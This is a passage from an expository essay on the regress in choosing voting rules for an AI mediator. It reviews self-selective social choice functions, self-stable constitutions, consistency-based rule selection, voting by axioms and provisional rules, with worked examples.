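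The regress is harmless if everyone agrees on a rule at some level, because any sensible procedure will adopt a rule everyone wants. It is also harmless if the rules people are seriously considering would all choose the same objective. The regress matters when people disagree about the rule along the same lines as they disagree about the statements.

### Rules that choose themselves

Economists have asked whether self-selection could at least eliminate some rules. Koray (2000), in *Self-selective social choice functions verify arrow and gibbard-satterthwaite theorems*, proposed it as a test of consistency. A rule that a society uses to choose among options passes if it also selects itself when the society uses it to choose among rival rules.

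When people submit rankings instead of approvals, the test is hard to pass. Suppose two of three people rank statement V first and U second among five, while the third ranks U second and V last. The Borda count gives four points for a first place, three for a second and so on, so U wins with nine points to V's eight. Suppose the group then uses the Borda count to choose between keeping that rule and making the first person a dictator, who would select V. With only two options, the Borda count is a simple majority vote. Two of the three people prefer V to U, so the dictatorship wins.

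Koray proved that, with three or more options, dictatorships are the only rules that select themselves in every case against every set of rivals. The theorem covers rules that are neutral between options and adopt any option that everybody ranks first. A dictatorship selects itself because the dictator prefers the rule that picks their favourite option. Any other rule would have to satisfy Arrow's independence condition to always select itself, and Arrow's theorem shows that only dictatorships can meet that condition along with the others.

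Koray and Slinko, in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, made the test easier by letting a constitution ban some rival rules in advance. If it bans only rules that could select a statement everyone likes less than some alternative, two kinds of rule pass the test. One is dictatorship. The other excludes every statement that everyone likes less than some alternative, then picks the remaining statement that a designated person likes least.

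Passing the test in a particular case is much easier, and is only weak evidence of quality. Koray and Slinko give an example with 19 voters and four options, here called W, X, Y and Z.

| Voters | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | W | Y | X | Z |
| 4 | X | W | Y | Z |
| 5 | Y | W | X | Z |
| 6 | Z | X | W | Y |

The Borda count selects W. X beats every other statement head to head, so the Schulze method selects X. A runoff between the two statements with the most first choices selects Y, and plurality, which counts only first choices, selects Z. Because each rule selects a different statement, people rank the rules as they rank the statements. If each rule is then used to choose among the four rules, it selects itself. This is true even of plurality, which 13 of the 19 people consider the worst of the four.

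Testing a rule against one rival at a time gives a more useful result. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) considers cases in which one option beats every other head to head. Among rules that treat people and options equally and respect unanimity, only the rule that selects this option passes the test against every rival. It passes because any rival selects either the same option or one that a majority likes less, and so cannot win a majority vote.

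This gives the Habermas Machine's voting rule some support, since the Schulze method selects such a statement whenever one exists. The support disappears when majorities form a cycle. In the earlier case with nine people, the Schulze method selects K, but five of the nine prefer M. If the group used the Schulze method to decide whether to keep it or switch to a rule that selects M, they would switch by five votes to four.

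All these tests assume that people judge a rule by the statement it selects today. Koray and Slinko acknowledge that some people may object to dictatorship on principle even when it would serve them well. Such people would be easier to reason with about objectives, but these tests do not represent them.

### Constitutions that last

A group that will use a mediator many times cannot know every future statement, so its members must judge a rule by how often it is likely to favour them. Barberà and Jackson study groups in this position in *Choosing How to Choose*. In their paper, a constitution has one voting rule for ordinary business and may have another for changing the constitution. A constitution is self-stable if the group, voting under its amendment rule, would not change it. Barberà and Jackson argue that only self-stable constitutions will endure.

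If everyone is equally likely to be on either side of future yes-or-no decisions, simple majority is stable, as the Rae–Taylor theorem would suggest. It can become unstable when people know more about how they are likely to vote. Suppose that, in a group of five, three cautious people each expect to support a tenth of proposed changes and two reformers each expect to support nine tenths. The cautious people would gain by requiring four votes for a change instead of three. The two rules give different results only when exactly three people support a change, and those three are usually the two reformers and one cautious person. Simple majority passes the change in these cases, and each cautious person has about a two-in-three chance of having opposed it. The three cautious people have enough votes under simple majority to raise the threshold to four. Lowering it again would then take four votes,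 and only the two reformers would want to.

The new constitution will last, but the reformers have no more reason to accept it than they had before the vote. A rule's stability shows that nobody with the power to change it wants to. Stability helps a designer who wants to avoid constant disputes, but it doesn't justify the rule.

A group that can change all of its rules may also vote to give its members unequal power. In *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, Gafni (2025) drops the requirement that a rule count everybody equally, with online organisations in mind whose members vote through software and can hold unequal numbers of votes. For example, three people under majority rule might consider a new rule that lets either of the first two pass a motion alone. If each person is equally likely to support or oppose any motion, the first two get their way 75% of the time under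 both rules, so they are indifferent between them. The third person's chance of getting their way falls from 75% to 50%. If the indifferent pair votes for the change, it passes by two to one, and the first person can then pass a motion alone to become dictator.

Gafni proves that when indifferent people may vote either way like this, only a dictatorship is safe from replacement. The proof covers yes-or-no rules under which extra support never defeats a motion. If indifferent people always keep the existing rule, a few other rules also survive, whatever the voters expect, but they all give power to very few people. One of them is a majority vote among three named people, however large the group is.

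Organisers should therefore keep some things out of ordinary votes. They could, for example, let participants change the objective but not the principle that each person's opinion counts equally. Requiring unanimity for changes also makes simple majority stable in a group with an odd number of members, because no change can benefit everyone. But Gafni warns that people who control ordinary decisions about budgets and appointments can make a higher-level rule meaningless. In a mediator, somebody who writes the questions and controls the candidate statements could get the results they want without changing the objective.

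### Letting the data pick the rule

*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing the voting rule that ranks alternatives most consistently, rather than holding a direct vote on the rule. The method starts with a list of acceptable rules and splits the voters into two random halves. It applies each rule to both halves and measures how far the two rankings differ. It repeats this over many random splits and picks the rule whose rankings differ least on average.

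If a rule gives very different answers for two random halves of the same population, its result depends heavily on who happened to take part. Berker and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where two panels reviewing the same submissions disagreed on more than half of the accepted papers. They also point out that a fixed method for choosing the rule makes it harder for an incumbent to switch rules before an election.

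A rule that returned the same ranking whatever people thought would be perfectly consistent, so Berker and colleagues admit only rules that treat voters and options equally. Selecting for consistency can still work against objectives that protect small groups. Suppose 20 of 1,000 participants form a cluster and half of them approve of a statement. A random half of the participants will include about ten of the 20, and the cluster's measured support will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. For a cluster of 980 people, the error would be under two points. A bridging score that depends on the small cluster will therefore vary more than a count of all approvals, and may be rejected because of it. This variation is a real drawback of bridging, but it has no bearing on whether the 20 people deserve protection.

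The method also needs someone to list the acceptable rules and choose how to measure the difference between two results. It replaces a disagreement about objectives with a narrower one about the list, which may be easier to settle.

### Voting on principles

A group might find it easier to agree on principles than on formulas. In *Voting by Axioms*, Schmidtlein and Endriss (2023) propose doing without a fixed voting rule. For each set of preferences, their method looks for the most appealing principles, or axioms, that together allow only one decision, and adopts that decision.

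A simplified version works with an ordered list, in which the first principle that settles the matter decides. A group might adopt these three:

1. If everyone ranks the same statement first, choose it.
2. If there is exactly one statement that nobody ranks last, choose it.
3. Choose the statement that most people rank first.

If the two clusters in the ten-person example have the same opposed rankings as before, with Q in the middle, the first principle doesn't apply and the second selects Q. If the group had put the third principle before the second, P would have won. Participants can understand a choice about the order of principles much more easily than a choice between the Schulze method and a proportional veto. But they still have to agree on the order, and if they vote on it, the regress returns.

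In *Axiomatic Choice*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) show that a decision can follow from a principle even though the procedure that produced it violates that principle. Suppose a council accepts only two policies for group statements, always publishing them and never publishing them. It wants the first policy when residents agree and the second when they are divided. A mediator that follows these instructions publishes only when residents agree, which is a third policy that the council never accepted.

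The problem can arise whenever principles concern the rule itself as well as its results. It cannot arise with the three principles above, because each states only which results are allowed for which preferences. An organiser who tells the losing side that a result follows from principles they accepted should therefore check that the whole procedure respects those principles too.

### Starting with a provisional rule

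Real constitutions have not solved the regress either. In 1787, the delegates who drafted the US Constitution declared that it would take effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it. The Articles of Confederation, then in force, required every state legislature to agree to any change. No existing rule authorised the drafters to settle for nine. Americans later came to accept the Constitution and have amended it under its own procedure.

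Ovadya takes a similar approach to ranking systems. Ideally, a representative assembly would approve bridging before a platform used it. But platforms already rank posts, usually without any democratic decision, and waiting for approval would leave the existing ranking in place. Ovadya sees no reason to treat an engagement-based feed as a more legitimate starting point, so he proposes bridging as the default until an assembly decides otherwise.

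The argument is persuasive for a social network, which cannot avoid ranking posts. It is less persuasive for a mediator, because a council can hold a consultation without publishing a machine-written group statement. If the council uses a mediator, it can at least say in advance that the objective is provisional and explain how people can change it.

The value of this promise depends on who can use it. Suppose the ten people start by counting approvals and a majority can change the rule. The six members of cluster a get their favourite statement under the existing rule and have no reason to change it. If the group starts with bridging instead, the same six can abolish it. So b2, b3 and b4 gain little from the possibility of revision as long as the group divides the same way on every question. They gain more if the group votes on the objective before anyone knows the questions, since the six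 are then less sure of always being in the majority.

An expiry date would also help, because supporters would have to win approval for the rule again, rather than keeping it until opponents assembled a majority. The organiser would have to say what happens if no rule wins approval. Returning to the old objective would defeat the purpose of the expiry date, while producing no statement would favour people who are happy with existing policy.

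Revision also comes too late for some people. If a ministry uses a group statement to justify a law, changing the mediator's objective a year later does not help anyone the law has already harmed. The organiser can tell them only that some rule had to come first and that this one was reasonable as a temporary measure. That may be enough when the stakes are low, but it does not explain why the organiser was entitled to choose among the several rules that could meet the same standard. A later vote can approve the choice, but the organiser also chose the procedure for that vote.
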